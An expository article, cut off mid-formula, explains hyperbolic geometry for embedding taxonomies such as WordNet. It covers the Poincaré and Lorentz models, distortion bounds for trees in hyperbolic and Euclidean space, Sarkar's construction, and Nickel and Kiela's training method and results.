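# Hyperbolic embeddings as a geometry for hierarchical concepts

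## What is hyperbolic space, and why might it suit a hierarchy?

Hyperbolic space is a geometry of constant negative curvature. Given a line and a point not on it, many lines pass through the point without ever meeting the first line. The angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees, and a circle's circumference grows exponentially with its radius. Since about 2017, machine-learning researchers have used this geometry to represent hierarchies of concepts. They give each concept a point, with general concepts near a chosen centre and specific ones further out. The geometry is attractive because the number of concepts in a branching hierarchy grows exponentially with depth, much as the circumference of a hyperbolic circle grows with its radius.

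Nearly all neural networks, including language models, compute in flat (Euclidean) space. Whether hyperbolic geometry describes them, or would improve them, depends on three separate claims: that the data is hierarchical, that a model's internal representation encodes the hierarchy, and that it does so through negative curvature. The third claim does not follow from the second, because a flat space can also encode a hierarchy exactly. For example, if every concept has its own coordinate, an owl can be represented by a 1 in the coordinates for owl, bird, animal and organism and a 0 everywhere else. This encoding needs as many dimensions as there are concepts.

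### Taxonomies and embeddings

A taxonomy is a set of concepts ordered by the relation "is a kind of". An owl is a kind of bird, and a bird is a kind of animal. Linguists call the more general concept the hypernym and the more specific one the hyponym, so animal is a hypernym of owl. The standard test taxonomy comes from WordNet, a lexical database of English begun at Princeton University in 1985. Each entry is a set of synonyms that share one meaning. Miller, Beckwith and colleagues (1993), in *Introduction to WordNet*, count one meaning as a hyponym of another if native speakers accept a sentence of the form "an x is a kind of y".

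The relation runs one way only, and it is transitive: if an owl is a bird and a bird is an animal, an owl is an animal. The chain from owl through bird and animal to organism therefore has three direct links but six ancestor-descendant pairs. The full list of such pairs is the transitive closure of the taxonomy. *Learning Continuous Hierarchies in the Lorentz Model of Hyperbolic Geometry* (Nickel and Kiela, 2018) reports 82,115 meanings for WordNet's nouns, with 769,130 pairs in the closure and a depth of 19, so the hierarchy is very wide and not very deep. A noun usually has a single immediate hypernym, which makes the hierarchy nearly a tree, but some nouns have several, so it is strictly a directed graph without cycles.

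An embedding assigns each member of such a set a point in some space. *Representation Tradeoffs for Hyperbolic Embeddings* (De Sa, Gu and colleagues, 2018) defines it as a map between two spaces that each have a notion of distance, and one way to judge it is by how well it preserves those distances. In a tree, the distance between two nodes is the number of links on the path between them. Owl and bird are 1 apart, and owl and organism are 3 apart. If owl and parrot are both directly under bird, they are 2 apart, because the path between them goes through bird. A faithful embedding has to reproduce all these distances, up to a common scale.

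### Growth

Curvature measures how a space departs from flatness. It is positive on a sphere, zero in the plane, and negative on a surface that is saddle-shaped at every point. Someone inside the space could detect it by measuring circles. The circumference of a circle of radius r is less than 2πr on a sphere and greater than 2πr in the hyperbolic plane, where curvature is negative. At curvature −1 the circumference is 2π sinh r, where sinh r = (eʳ − e⁻ʳ)/2. This is very close to 2πr when r is small, but beyond a few units, each further unit of radius multiplies the circumference by about 2.7.

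Nickel and Kiela (2017), in *Poincaré Embeddings for Learning Hierarchical Representations*, set this beside a regular tree with branching factor b, which has (b + 1)bˡ⁻¹ nodes at level l. With b = 3 the numbers run close together:

| Radius, or level | Circle in the plane | Circle in the hyperbolic plane | Nodes at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 | 7.4 | 4 |
| 2 | 12.6 | 22.8 | 12 |
| 5 | 31.4 | 466 | 324 |
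| 10 | 62.8 | about 69,000 | 78,732 |

Suppose this tree is drawn with its root at the centre and each level on a circle one unit further out. In the plane, the 78,732 nodes at level 10 share a circle of circumference 63, so each gets less than a thousandth of a unit. Neighbouring nodes from different main branches almost touch, although they are 20 links apart in the tree. In hyperbolic space, the circle at the same radius is long enough to give each node nearly nine tenths of a unit. A tree with more children per node can be accommodated by making the links longer. If each node has b children and the levels are ln b apart, the circumference grows by about a factor of b per level, matching the growth in the number of nodes.

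Hyperbolic space also has most of its room far from the centre, where most of a tree's nodes go. A flat disc of radius 10 has 19% of its area within one unit of the rim. A hyperbolic disc of the same radius has 63% there, since its area is 2π(cosh r − 1), where cosh r = (eʳ + e⁻ʳ)/2. In the tree above, two thirds of all nodes down to level 10 are on level 10. The difference between the two spaces grows with the number of dimensions. In n dimensions, the volume of a ball grows like e⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾ʳ in hyperbolic space and like rⁿ in flat space, as *Hyperbolic Multimodal Continual Learning* (2026) explains. In 1996, Xerox patented a way of using the same property to display large trees on a screen without clutter.

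Still, enough room for the nodes is not the same thing as correct distances between them. For that one needs coordinates and a formula.

### Two models of the same space

Every flat map of hyperbolic space distorts distances, as does every flat map of the whole globe. Geometers therefore use models, which are coordinate systems with a rule for distance, and two of these models are relevant here.

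The Poincaré ball fits the entire space inside a ball of radius 1. The distance between points x and y is

d(x, y) = arcosh( 1 + 2‖x − y‖² / ((1 − ‖x‖²)(1 − ‖y‖²)) ),

where ‖x‖ is the ordinary length of the vector x and arcosh is the inverse of cosh. The two factors in the denominator shrink to zero at the edge, so distances there grow without bound and the edge itself is infinitely far away. A point that looks 0.46 of the way out is at hyperbolic distance 1 from the centre. At 0.987 the distance is 5, and at 0.9999 it is about 10. The ball shows angles correctly. Shortest paths are diameters, or arcs of circles that meet the edge at right angles, so that they bend in towards the centre. Nickel and Kiela pointed out what this means for a taxonomy. The root, placed at the centre, is fairly close to everything, while leaves near the edge can be far from one another. In the running example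 organism would sit in the middle and owl near the rim, an arrangement known as radial order. Their method finds such positions by training.

The Lorentz model spends one more coordinate. A point has a time-like coordinate x₀ and n spatial ones, and the usual inner product gets a minus sign in the first place:

⟨x, y⟩ = −x₀y₀ + x₁y₁ + … + xₙyₙ.

The space consists of all points with ⟨x, x⟩ = −1 and x₀ > 0. They form an upward-opening bowl, one of the two sheets of a hyperboloid, and the bottom of the bowl, (1, 0, …, 0), serves as the origin. The distance between two points is d(x, y) = arcosh(−⟨x, y⟩). Nickel and Kiela moved to this model in 2018 because its distance formula has no fraction that becomes unstable near an edge, and because training steps can follow shortest paths exactly.

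Dividing the spatial coordinates of a point on the bowl by 1 + x₀ gives the corresponding point in the ball. The inverse map sends a point y in the ball to the point on the bowl with x₀ = (1 + ‖y‖²)/(1 − ‖y‖²) and spatial part 2y/(1 − ‖y‖²). The conversion preserves distances, so researchers can use whichever model is more convenient. They often compute in the Lorentz model and draw their pictures in the ball.

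Both models can be defined for any negative curvature −c. The ball then has radius 1/√c, points on the bowl satisfy ⟨x, x⟩ = −1/c, and the Lorentz distance becomes (1/√c) arcosh(−c⟨x, y⟩).

A neural network, however, produces ordinary flat vectors, and something has to carry them into the curved space. The exponential map at the origin does this. Picture a flat sheet touching the space at the origin, the tangent space. The map takes an arrow v on that sheet and walks from the origin in the arrow's direction, along a shortest path, for the arrow's length. The logarithmic map is the way back: from a point to the arrow that leads there. In the Lorentz model Byrman, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Hyperbolic Are Hyperbolic Vision-Language Models?*, write the exponential map as

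exp₀(v) = ( cosh(√c‖v‖)/√c , sinh(√c‖v‖) · v/(√c‖v‖) ),

with the time-like coordinate first. Its inverse gives an arrow of length arcosh(√c x₀)/√c in the direction of the point's spatial part. For the ball, Ganea, Bécigneul and Hofmann (2018), in *Hyperbolic Neural Networks*, derive

exp₀(v) = tanh(√c‖v‖) · v/(√c‖v‖) and log₀(y) = artanh(√c‖y‖) · y/(√c‖y‖).

Here tanh is sinh divided by cosh, and artanh is the inverse of tanh. The ball's usual convention doubles lengths at the centre, so v lands at distance 2‖v‖ from it. Each map keeps the vector's direction and changes only its length. As c goes to zero, the maps approach the identity and the geometry becomes Euclidean.

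### Why siblings end up joined through their parent

A small calculation, based on an example from De Sa and colleagues, explains most of the interest in hyperbolic embeddings. A parent, bird, is at the origin, and its two children, owl and parrot, are each at distance r from it, in directions at right angles to each other. The calculation compares the length of the direct route between the children with the length of the route through the parent, which is 2r.

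If two children lie at distance r from their parent in perpendicular directions, the direct distance between them in the plane is √2 · r, which is 0.71 of the route through the parent for every r. In a tree the ratio is 1, because the only route between the children passes through the parent. In the Lorentz model with c = 1, the children have coordinates (cosh r, sinh r, 0) and (cosh r, 0, sinh r). Their Lorentzian inner product is −cosh² r, so the direct distance is arcosh(cosh² r). At r = 1 this is 1.51, or 0.76 of the route through the parent, and at r = 5 it is 9.31, or 0.93. The direct route is never shorter by more than ln 2, about 0.69 of a unit, so the ratio tends to 1 as r grows, as in a tree.

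A parent with hundreds of children cannot place them all at right angles to one another in two dimensions. But in the hyperbolic plane, for any angle above zero, the ratio of the direct distance between two children to the path through their parent still approaches 1 as r, the length of each link, grows. With only 10 degrees between the children, the ratio is 0.51 at r = 5 and 0.95 at r = 50, compared with 0.09 at any r in the flat plane. Distances between crowded siblings can therefore be close to those in a tree if the links are long enough. Theorems on distortion, the largest stretch of any distance divided by the smallest, address how long the links must be for a whole tree and how closely flat space can match its distances.

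### Scale, and the dimensionless radius

The same calculation at r = 0.1 gives a ratio of 0.708, against 0.707 in the plane. Near the origin, hyperbolic space is almost flat, much as a garden is flat on a round Earth. A figure's proportions therefore depend on its size, unlike in Euclidean geometry, where enlarging a figure leaves its proportions unchanged. De Sa and colleagues stress that because hyperbolic space is not scale invariant, multiplying all the link lengths of a tree by the same factor before embedding it changes the quality of the embedding.

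It follows that the curvature of a model, taken alone, says very little. The parameter c fixes a unit of length, 1/√c, and what counts is how far out the points lie in that unit. If one divides c by four and doubles every distance, nothing about the shape has changed. Byrman and colleagues accordingly treat being hyperbolic as a matter of degree. A usable measure of the degree comes from Kim, Kim and Jang (2026), in *Is the Geometry Doing the Work?*. They multiply √c by ρ, the length of a point's spatial part in the Lorentz model, and call the product the dimensionless radius:

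u = √c · ρ.

The distance from the origin along the surface, in units of 1/√c, is then arsinh u, where arsinh is the inverse of sinh. The ratio u / arsinh u is the length of a circle through the point divided by the length of a flat circle with the same radius. The circle is 10% longer than the flat one at about u = 0.84 and 13.5% longer at u = 1. Kim and colleagues use u = 1 as a rough marker for noticeably curved geometry, and state that nothing abrupt happens there. In the example of the two children, r = 1 corresponds to u = 1.18 and r = 5 to u = 74, so strongly tree-like behaviour appears only well beyond u = 1.

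If a model with c = 0.1 places its points at ρ = 1, then u is 0.32, the excess is under 2%, and the model is effectively Euclidean. If another model with the same c places its points at ρ = 100, then u is about 32 and curvature dominates its distances. A paper that reports a learned c but no radii therefore has not shown that its model uses hyperbolic geometry.

### Hidden states and probes

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, called its token embedding. *Hyperbolic Large Language Models* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that these vectors lie in flat space in nearly all models. The token embedding for "owl" is the same in every sentence. Each layer then adds a vector that depends on the surrounding tokens, and the total so far is the token's hidden state at that layer. *Understanding AI from the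 Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes the hidden state as this sum.

To find out what hidden states contain, researchers train a probe, a small model that takes them as input and predicts some property, such as how many links separate two nouns in WordNet. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method and its weaknesses. The best-known weakness is that a successful probe shows that information is available in the hidden states, but not that the model uses it. *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction. A probe that measures hyperbolic distances also has to map the flat hidden states into a curved space first, so any curvature it finds may come from the probe rather than the hidden states.

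## How faithfully can a tree be placed in hyperbolic and in Euclidean space?

The stretch of a pair of nodes is their distance in the embedding divided by their distance in the tree. The distortion of an embedding is its largest stretch divided by its smallest, so if the stretches range from 2 to 3, the distortion is 1.5. A perfect embedding has distortion 1, and changing the unit of length does not affect the distortion. A single badly placed pair can determine the distortion, so De Sa and colleagues also use the mean relative error over all pairs, whose best value is 0. The theorems below concern distortion, the worst-case measure.

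### The smallest tree that does not fit

Any three points whose distances satisfy the triangle inequality fit in the plane as a triangle, possibly a flattened one, but four points sometimes cannot be placed exactly in Euclidean space of any dimension. Suppose bird has three children, owl, parrot and robin, each at distance 1 from bird and 2 from its siblings. Since 1 + 1 = 2, an exact copy in Euclidean space needs bird at the midpoint between owl and parrot, and also between owl and robin. Parrot and robin then occupy the same point, although they are 2 apart in the tree. Linial's *Finite Metric Spaces* gives essentially this argument.

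The best compromise puts bird in the centre and its three children around it at distance 1, separated by angles of 120 degrees. Siblings are then √3 apart instead of 2, so the distortion is 2/√3, or about 1.155. Har-Peled (2022) shows in *Finite Metric Spaces and Partitions* why no other arrangement does better. If an arrangement is enlarged until all siblings are at least 2 apart, the smallest circle enclosing the three children has a radius of at least 2/√3, so at least one child is at least that far from bird.

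More children make matters worse, but only up to a point. Let bird have m children, let y₁, …, yₘ be the arrows from bird to each of them, and enlarge the arrangement so that siblings are at least 2 apart and no child is further than D from bird. The squared distances between siblings, added over all pairs, come to m(‖y₁‖² + … + ‖yₘ‖²) − ‖y₁ + … + yₘ‖², which is at most m²D². There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs and each contributes at least 4. Therefore

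D ≥ √(2(m − 1)/m).

This bound is 1.155 for three children, 1.34 for ten and 1.41 for a hundred, and it never exceeds √2. Placing the children at the corners of a regular simplex (the generalisation of the equilateral triangle and the tetrahedron) attains the bound, but requires m − 1 dimensions for m children.

In the hyperbolic plane with curvature −1, the 120-degree arrangement of three children has distortion 1.12 when the links have length 1, and 1.03 when they have length 5. The distortion approaches 1 as the links grow. The same arrangement might not work for a whole tree, where every child has children of its own and the branches could collide.

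### Sarkar's construction

It does work. Sarkar (2011), in *Low Distortion Delaunay Embedding of Trees in Hyperbolic Plane*, proved that every finite tree fits in the hyperbolic plane with distortion as close to 1 as one likes. His method involves no training. De Sa and colleagues write it out for the Poincaré disc, the two-dimensional Poincaré ball:

1. Choose a length τ for all links. Put the root at the origin and space its children evenly on a circle of radius (e^τ − 1)/(e^τ + 1), which is at hyperbolic distance τ from the origin.
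2. Take a node a that already has a position, and its parent b. Reflect the disc so that a moves to the origin. This reflection is an inversion in a circle, and it preserves all hyperbolic distances. The parent lands at some point z.
3. Place the children of a on the same circle as in step 1. If a has q links in all, one to its parent and q − 1 to its children, the children go at angles 2π/q, 4π/q and so on, counted from the direction of z. Parent and children are then evenly spread around a.
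4. Apply the reflection again. Nodes a and b return to their old positions, and the children come along, each at distance exactly τ from a.
5. Do the same for every child, until the tree is complete.

With τ = 2 and three links at every node, the root's children lie 76% of the way to the rim and its grandchildren 95%. The nodes look more crowded towards the rim, but after the reflection every node has the same surroundings as the root.

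Branches stay apart in hyperbolic space because a distant region takes up little of the view from a node. Suppose a line crosses one of the node's links at right angles, at distance s from the node. In the flat plane, the region beyond that line spans 90 degrees on either side of the link, as seen from the node. In the hyperbolic plane it spans only an angle α on either side, where tan(α/2) = e^(−s). At s = 5, α is 0.77 degrees, so everything beyond the midpoint of a link of length 10 fits in a wedge about 1.5 degrees wide. A node can have many such wedges without overlap. Sarkar confines each subtree to its own wedge, so each node's territory, meaning all points closer to it than to any other node, touches only the territories of its parent and children.

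### Why longer links reduce the error

A path in the tree turns at each node it passes through, and the direct route between its ends cuts the corners. Sarkar's central lemma limits the saving. If two branches leave a node with at least an angle 2β between them, the direct route from any point in one branch to any point in the other is shorter than the route through the node by at most

ν = −2 ln tan(β/2),

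however far out the two points are. In flat space the saving has no such limit, since it grows in proportion to the distances.

A path of p links has length pτ and makes p − 1 turns, so the distance between its ends is at least pτ − (p − 1)ν and at most pτ. If τ is at least ν(1 + ε)/ε, each turn shortens this distance by at most a fraction ε/(1 + ε) of a link. Every distance is then at least pτ/(1 + ε), so the distortion is at most 1 + ε. Lengthening the links reduces the distortion because the loss per turn stays fixed while the distances grow.

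De Sa and colleagues give the link length in terms of deg_max, the largest number of links at any node:

τ = ((1 + ε)/ε) · 2 ln(2 deg_max/π).

For a distortion of 1.1, τ is 41 if the busiest node has 10 links, 91 if it has 100, and 142 if it has 1,000, so each tenfold increase in links adds only about 50. The formula does not include depth or the total number of nodes, so the same τ works for a tree of depth 5 and one of depth 5,000. But distance from the centre grows with depth, and at τ = 91 a leaf 19 levels down can be some 1,700 units out, far beyond what ordinary computer arithmetic can represent in the disc.

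One can also keep the link lengths fixed and increase the magnitude of the curvature, c, because only the length in units of 1/√c matters. *Minimax Rates for Hyperbolic Hierarchical Learning* (2026) uses this form of the construction.

Extra dimensions allow somewhat shorter links. De Sa and colleagues place the children on a sphere around their parent, where there is more room to keep them apart, and choose their positions from the corners of a cube inscribed in the sphere. But according to *Low-distortion and GPU-compatible Tree Embeddings in Hyperbolic Space* (2025), the necessary τ stops falling once the dimension exceeds about log(deg_max) + 1, which is a handful of dimensions even for a node with a thousand links.

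### Euclidean space with unlimited dimensions

A star can be embedded in Euclidean space with distortion at most √2. Deep trees require more distortion because they contain star-like shapes at every scale. In 1986 Jean Bourgain proved that the minimum distortion for the complete binary tree of depth k, in which every node above the bottom level has two children, is of order √(log k) in any number of dimensions. In 1999 Jiří Matoušek proved that every tree with n nodes can be embedded with distortion at most of order √(log log n). The two results match because a complete binary tree of depth k has about 2ᵏ⁺¹ nodes, so log log n is close to log k.

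Linial and Saks (2003), in *The Euclidean Distortion of Complete Binary Trees*, prove the lower bound in under three pages. Their argument looks for a fork: an ancestor u, a node v that lies h levels below it, and two nodes w and w′ that lie another h levels down, in different branches below v. In the tree, v is the midpoint of the path from u to w and also of the path from u to w′, while w and w′ are 2h apart. If an embedding f kept both paths straight, w and w′ would land on the same point, just as parrot and robin did. Each path therefore has to bend at v. Linial and Saks measure the bend by

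‖f(u) − 2f(v) + f(w)‖ / 2h,

which is zero when v sits exactly halfway.

Linial and Saks next show that the bends cannot all be large. They shrink the embedding until no distance exceeds its value in the tree, then follow one path from the root to a leaf. The path contains on the order of k log k stretches whose length is a power of two, from two neighbouring links up to roughly the whole path. Summing the parallelogram identity over these stretches shows that their squared bends total at most k, so the average squared bend is of order 1/log k. By averaging over all leaves as well, they find a fork in which both bends are of order 1/√(log k). In the embedding, the distance between w and w′ is at most 2h times the sum of the two bends, so it has shrunk by a factor of order √(log k).

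The square root makes the penalty mild. It arises because a small increase in a path's length in flat space allows a much larger sideways deviation. A route 1% longer than the straight line between its ends can bow out at the middle by about 7% of the line's length. *Metric Dichotomies* (Mendel, 2007) describes Matoušek's version of the proof, in which the prongs of a fork can be a distance of order √δ apart even if both paths of the fork are within a factor 1 + δ of straight.

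For WordNet's 82,115 nouns, √(ln ln n) is about 1.6, and for a taxonomy a million times larger it would be about 1.8. These figures show how slowly the distortion grows with n, but they are not distortions themselves, because the theorems leave a constant factor open.

The known constants are of little help. Kloeckner's *Yet another short proof of Bourgain's distorsion estimate* (2013) gives a lower bound of √(log₂ k)/(2√2), up to smaller terms. At WordNet's depth of 19 the formula gives 0.73, which is uninformative because every embedding has a distortion of at least 1. It reaches 1 only at depth 256, for a tree of some 10⁷⁷ nodes. For a real taxonomy the star gives a stronger bound, since a single concept with a hundred children forces a distortion of 1.41. Linial describes a polynomial-time method, based on semidefinite programming, that could in principle compute a given taxonomy's lowest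 Euclidean distortion to any precision needed. For WordNet's nouns, however, it would have to handle a matrix with 6.7 billion entries.

Some large trees avoid even this penalty. In *Trees and Markov convexity*, Lee, Naor and Peres (2007) proved that an infinite tree fits in Euclidean space of unlimited dimension with finite distortion unless it contains arbitrarily large complete binary trees with almost no distortion, so repeated branching is the only obstacle. As they note, Bourgain deduced from his theorem that the hyperbolic plane, which has room for all these binary trees, cannot be placed in such a space with bounded distortion.

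### Euclidean space with few dimensions

The penalty looks quite different when the number of dimensions d is small and fixed. Babilon, Matoušek and colleagues (2003), in *Low-Distortion Embeddings of Trees*, point out that a star with n nodes then needs a distortion of order n^(1/d), simply for lack of space. The same count works for a complete binary tree of depth k. Scale the embedding so that no distance shrinks and none grows by more than a factor D. The 2ᵏ leaves are at least 2 apart, so balls of radius 1 around them do not overlap. All the leaves lie within Dk of the root, so all the balls fit inside one ball of radius Dk + 1. Comparing volumes gives 2ᵏ ≤ (Dk + 1)ᵈ, or

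D ≥ (2^(k/d) − 1)/k.

This grows exponentially with depth:

| Depth of binary tree | Least distortion in the plane | In 3 dimensions | In 10 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | no bound | no bound |
| 20 | 51 | 5.0 | no bound |
| 40 | about 26,000 | 258 | no bound |
| 100 | about 10¹³ | about 10⁸ | 10 |

"No bound" marks cases where the formula gives less than 1. The least possible distortion may be higher than these values, since the argument uses only the volume that the leaves take up.

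A similar count for WordNet, whose 82,115 nodes are at least 1 apart and at most 19 from the root, gives a lower bound on distortion of 7.5 in the Euclidean plane and 1.1 in three dimensions. It gives no useful bound in four or more dimensions. The contrast with Sarkar's two-dimensional hyperbolic embedding is therefore large in the plane, where readers are likely to make the comparison because hyperbolic embeddings are pictured there, but it shrinks quickly as dimensions are added.

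In the plane, the counting estimate is also close to the worst-case distortion. Babilon and colleagues constructed a planar embedding with distortion of order √n for every tree of n nodes with links of equal length. Stars require distortion of this order, so no general method can do better. The textbook chapter *Embedding Finite Metric Spaces into Normed Spaces* presents the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, by which any n points in Euclidean space can be mapped to a space with on the order of log n dimensions while their distances change by only a few per cent. Matoušek's bound therefore still holds in that many dimensions, up to a constant factor.

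### Loops and several parents

Sarkar's guarantee applies to trees, and many taxonomies are not quite trees. Suppose that a taxonomy lists dog under both canine and domestic animal, and both of these under animal. The four concepts then form a loop of four links, with opposite concepts two links apart. A square in Euclidean space represents this loop with distortion √2. A square in hyperbolic space does no better, and its distortion increases as the links get longer. It is 1.51 when the corners are at distance 1 from the centre and 1.86 at distance 5, and it approaches 2 as the distance grows. The long links that reduce distortion in the branching parts of a taxonomy therefore increase it in the loops.

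De Sa and colleagues embed a graph that is not a tree in two stages. They first approximate it by a tree with links of varying length, then embed that tree. The approximation can badly distort distances. For example, cutting one link of a six-link loop turns it into a tree but increases the distance between two neighbours from 1 to 5. Adding nodes sometimes removes the error. If three concepts are all directly linked to one another, linking each one only to a new central node half a unit away gives a tree that preserves their distances exactly.

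De Sa and colleagues report that the two-stage method achieves a mean average precision (MAP) of 0.989 on WordNet in two dimensions, compared with 0.87 for Nickel and Kiela's trained embedding in 200 dimensions. MAP is a score from 0 to 1 for how well a node's nearest neighbours in the embedding match its true neighbours in the graph. It doesn't measure whether distant concepts are the right distance apart, so a high MAP does not imply low distortion.

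For arbitrary graphs, going through trees loses its theoretical advantage. Bourgain showed in 1985 that any n points whose distances satisfy the triangle inequality fit in Euclidean space with distortion of order log n, and some highly connected graphs need that much. Sarkar obtains the same order for the hyperbolic plane by picking the approximating tree at random, but the bound on how much each distance is stretched holds only on average.

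The quality of an embedding depends on whether the distances are close to those of a tree, and a tree-shaped description of the data does not settle that. Popescu (2026), in *Euclidean Embeddings of Acyclic Hypergraph Line Metrics*, studies overlapping sets that can be organised into a tree. In one of his examples, every two sets are at distance 1, but the only valid tree is a chain whose ends are n − 1 apart. Popescu nevertheless shows that every graph in the class contains another tree that stretches no distance more than fourfold. The Euclidean distortion bound for trees, of order √(log log n), therefore holds for the whole class, including graphs with loops.

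### Do trees fit in Euclidean space?

De Sa and colleagues write that trees cannot be embedded in Euclidean space with arbitrarily low distortion, however many dimensions it has. A star with three leaves is enough to prove this. The shorter claim that trees do not fit in Euclidean space suggests that the distortion must be large. That is fair for deep trees in two or three dimensions, but no theorem here implies a large distortion for a taxonomy of WordNet's size in the hundreds of dimensions that most neural networks use.

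The obstacle is the Euclidean way of measuring length, not flatness, as the slogan also implies. Every tree fits exactly in a flat space if distance is measured by adding up the differences in each coordinate, as for a taxi in a city with a rectangular street grid. In the encoding with one coordinate per concept, owl and parrot differ in two coordinates, so their city-block distance is 2, as in the tree. (Their squared Euclidean distance is also 2, a fact that some probes of language models use.) Lee, de Mesmay and Moharrami (2011) proved that on the order of log n dimensions, rather than one per concept, are enough for a distortion of 1 + ε. City-block space is flat, but it has many shortest routes between most pairs of points. Two paths can therefore share their first half, then separate, and both still be as short as possible. A fork in a tree requires this, and Euclidean space does not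 allow it.

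## How are taxonomies learned as points in hyperbolic space?

Nickel and Kiela's 2017 method needs only a list of related pairs, which may be incomplete, whereas Sarkar's construction needs the whole tree in advance. The method starts with all concepts at random points near one another, then moves them in small steps until related concepts are closer together than unrelated ones. Most later work on learned hyperbolic embeddings builds on this method.

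### The pairs and the loss

The input is the transitive closure of WordNet's nouns, which contains 743,241 pairs among 82,115 nouns according to the 2017 paper (the 2018 paper gives a slightly higher figure). The pair of owl and bird records only that the two are related, not which is more general or whether the link between them is direct.

Training compares each related pair with unrelated ones. For a pair (u, v), the program draws ten nouns v′ at random that have no link to u, called negative samples, and computes

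L = −log( e^(−d(u,v)) / (e^(−d(u,v)) + Σ e^(−d(u,v′))) ),

where d is the distance in the Poincaré ball. This is the version in Dhingra, Shallue and colleagues (2018), in *Embedding Text in Hyperbolic Spaces*; the 2017 paper prints the formula without its minus sign. The total loss is the sum over all pairs, and training tries to make it small.

Suppose owl is at distance 2 from bird and 3 from each of its ten negative samples. Then L is 1.54. If the negatives move to distance 6, L falls to 0.17, and at distance 10 it is 0.003. Once unrelated nouns are clearly further away than related ones, moving them even further barely lowers L. Nickel and Kiela wanted this property because two concepts on different branches, such as owl and parrot, may still belong fairly near each other.

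### Riemannian gradient descent

Ordinary gradient descent computes the gradient ∇L, the direction in which the loss L rises fastest, and takes a small step in the opposite direction. In the ball, a step that is small in coordinates can be large in hyperbolic distance. At a point θ, a short coordinate step of length s covers a hyperbolic distance of about 2s/(1 − ‖θ‖²), which becomes very large near the edge.

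Riemannian gradient descent corrects for this twice. The slope per unit of hyperbolic distance is (1 − ‖θ‖²)/2 times the ordinary gradient, and converting the step back into coordinates brings in the same factor again. The full update is

θ ← proj( θ − η · (1 − ‖θ‖²)²/4 · ∇L ),

where η is the learning rate. The rescaling factor is 0.25 at the centre, 0.009 at ‖θ‖ = 0.9 and 0.0001 at ‖θ‖ = 0.99.

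Each update moves a point in a straight line through the coordinates rather than along the shortest hyperbolic path, so a large update can move it outside the ball. The proj operation then moves the point back to 0.00001 inside the edge, at a hyperbolic distance of about 12 from the centre.

All coordinates start between −0.001 and 0.001. Nickel and Kiela use a tenth of the normal learning rate for the first ten passes through the data, called the burn-in phase. This lets the points settle into sensible directions before they move far out, since a point that reaches the rim on the wrong side of the ball must travel a long distance to get back.

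Dhingra and colleagues removed the need for the projection by storing each point's direction and length separately and passing the length through a function whose values always lie between 0 and 1. No point can then leave the ball, and standard optimisers such as Adam work unchanged. Their version reached its best result after about 20 passes, while the original took hundreds. Its MAP was 0.875 in 20 dimensions, slightly above the original's, but 0.736 in five, well below it.

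### Why general terms drift to the centre

The distance from owl to bird equals the distance from bird to owl, so the loss doesn't depend on which is the hypernym. How far a noun lies from the origin is determined by how many relations it has. The average noun has nine ancestors, while "entity", at the top of the hierarchy, is related to every other noun. For a leaf such as a species of owl, nearly all nouns can be drawn as negative samples, including its own siblings. Minimising the loss therefore pushes the leaves apart and outwards, and keeps "entity" near the origin, where its distances to all of them are small.

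When leaves lie evenly around a circle, the centre has the shortest average distance to them. If the circle has radius 5 in the hyperbolic plane, that average is 5. A point 2 units off-centre is closer to some leaves, but its average distance to all of them is 5.9. In the flat plane, the same move raises the average only to 5.2, so the centre has a larger advantage in hyperbolic space.

*Poincaré GloVe* (Tifrea, Bécigneul and Ganea, 2018) points out that a loss based only on distances stays the same if the whole embedding shifts in a way that preserves distances, as in the reflections in Sarkar's construction. One such shift would put "owl" at the origin and "entity" away from it without changing the loss. Starting all points near the origin makes it likely that the middle of the taxonomy stays there, but the loss does not enforce this.

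In their 2018 paper, Nickel and Kiela tested how closely a noun's distance from the origin, ‖θ‖, follows its place in the hierarchy. They gave each noun a rank, its number of steps from the root divided by the sum of that number and the length of the longest path from the noun down to a leaf. The Spearman correlation between this rank and ‖θ‖, which would be 1 if the two orderings agreed completely, was 0.57 for five-dimensional Poincaré embeddings of WordNet's nouns and 0.59 for ten-dimensional ones. Distance from the origin is therefore a useful but rough sign of generality.

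### Results on WordNet and HyperLex

Nickel and Kiela ran two tests on WordNet. In reconstruction, the model trains on all pairs, and the score measures whether each noun's relatives lie nearer to it than unrelated nouns do. In link prediction, the model trains on only some of the pairs, and the score covers the rest. The mean rank is the average position of a true relative when ranked by distance among the unrelated nouns, so 1 is perfect.

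| Dimensions | Reconstruction: MAP | Mean rank | Link prediction: MAP | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.823 | 4.9 | 0.825 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 0.851 | 4.0 | 0.852 | 4.3 |
| 50 | 0.86 | 4.0 | 0.863 | 4.6 |
| 200 | 0.87 | 3.8 | 0.855 | 4.6 |

Hyperbolic embeddings with five dimensions do nearly as well as those with 200. Euclidean embeddings scored far lower in the same paper, but Bansal and Benton (2021) later found, in *Comparing Euclidean and Hyperbolic Embeddings on the WordNet Nouns Hypernymy Graph*, that they had been tested at a disadvantage.

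Link prediction tests whether an embedding can recover hidden pairs from a taxonomy's transitive closure. If bird–organism is hidden, bird–animal and animal–organism may still be there, and together they imply it. *Geometry-Aware Hyperbolic Residual-Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, on a similar test, a baseline that chains known links in this way without any learning has a recall of about 80% within ten guesses. A good link-prediction score is therefore mainly evidence that an embedding respects transitivity, not that it can discover new facts.

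HyperLex is a harder test of meaning. It contains 2,163 noun pairs that people rated from 0 to 10 for how far the first is a type of the second. Nickel and Kiela took their five-dimensional WordNet embedding, without further training, and scored "u is a v" as

−(1 + α(‖v‖ − ‖u‖)) · d(u, v), with α = 1,000.

The Spearman correlation with the human ratings was 0.512. The best earlier method in the comparison reached 0.283, and the best that also used WordNet reached 0.240. The same embedding was right on 86% of the yes-or-no questions about hypernyms in WBLESS.

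With α this large, the formula behaves oddly. The score is positive whenever v is nearer the centre than u by more than 0.001, and it then rises with distance, so it favours a large gap in generality over closeness. Tifrea and colleagues mainly object that the score changes when the whole embedding shifts, because it depends on ‖u‖ and ‖v‖.

### What the Lorentz model changed

In the Lorentz model, the exponential map has a simple closed formula at every point, not only at the origin. The shortest path that sets out from θ along an arrow v ends at

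exp_θ(v) = cosh(‖v‖) θ + sinh(‖v‖) v/‖v‖,

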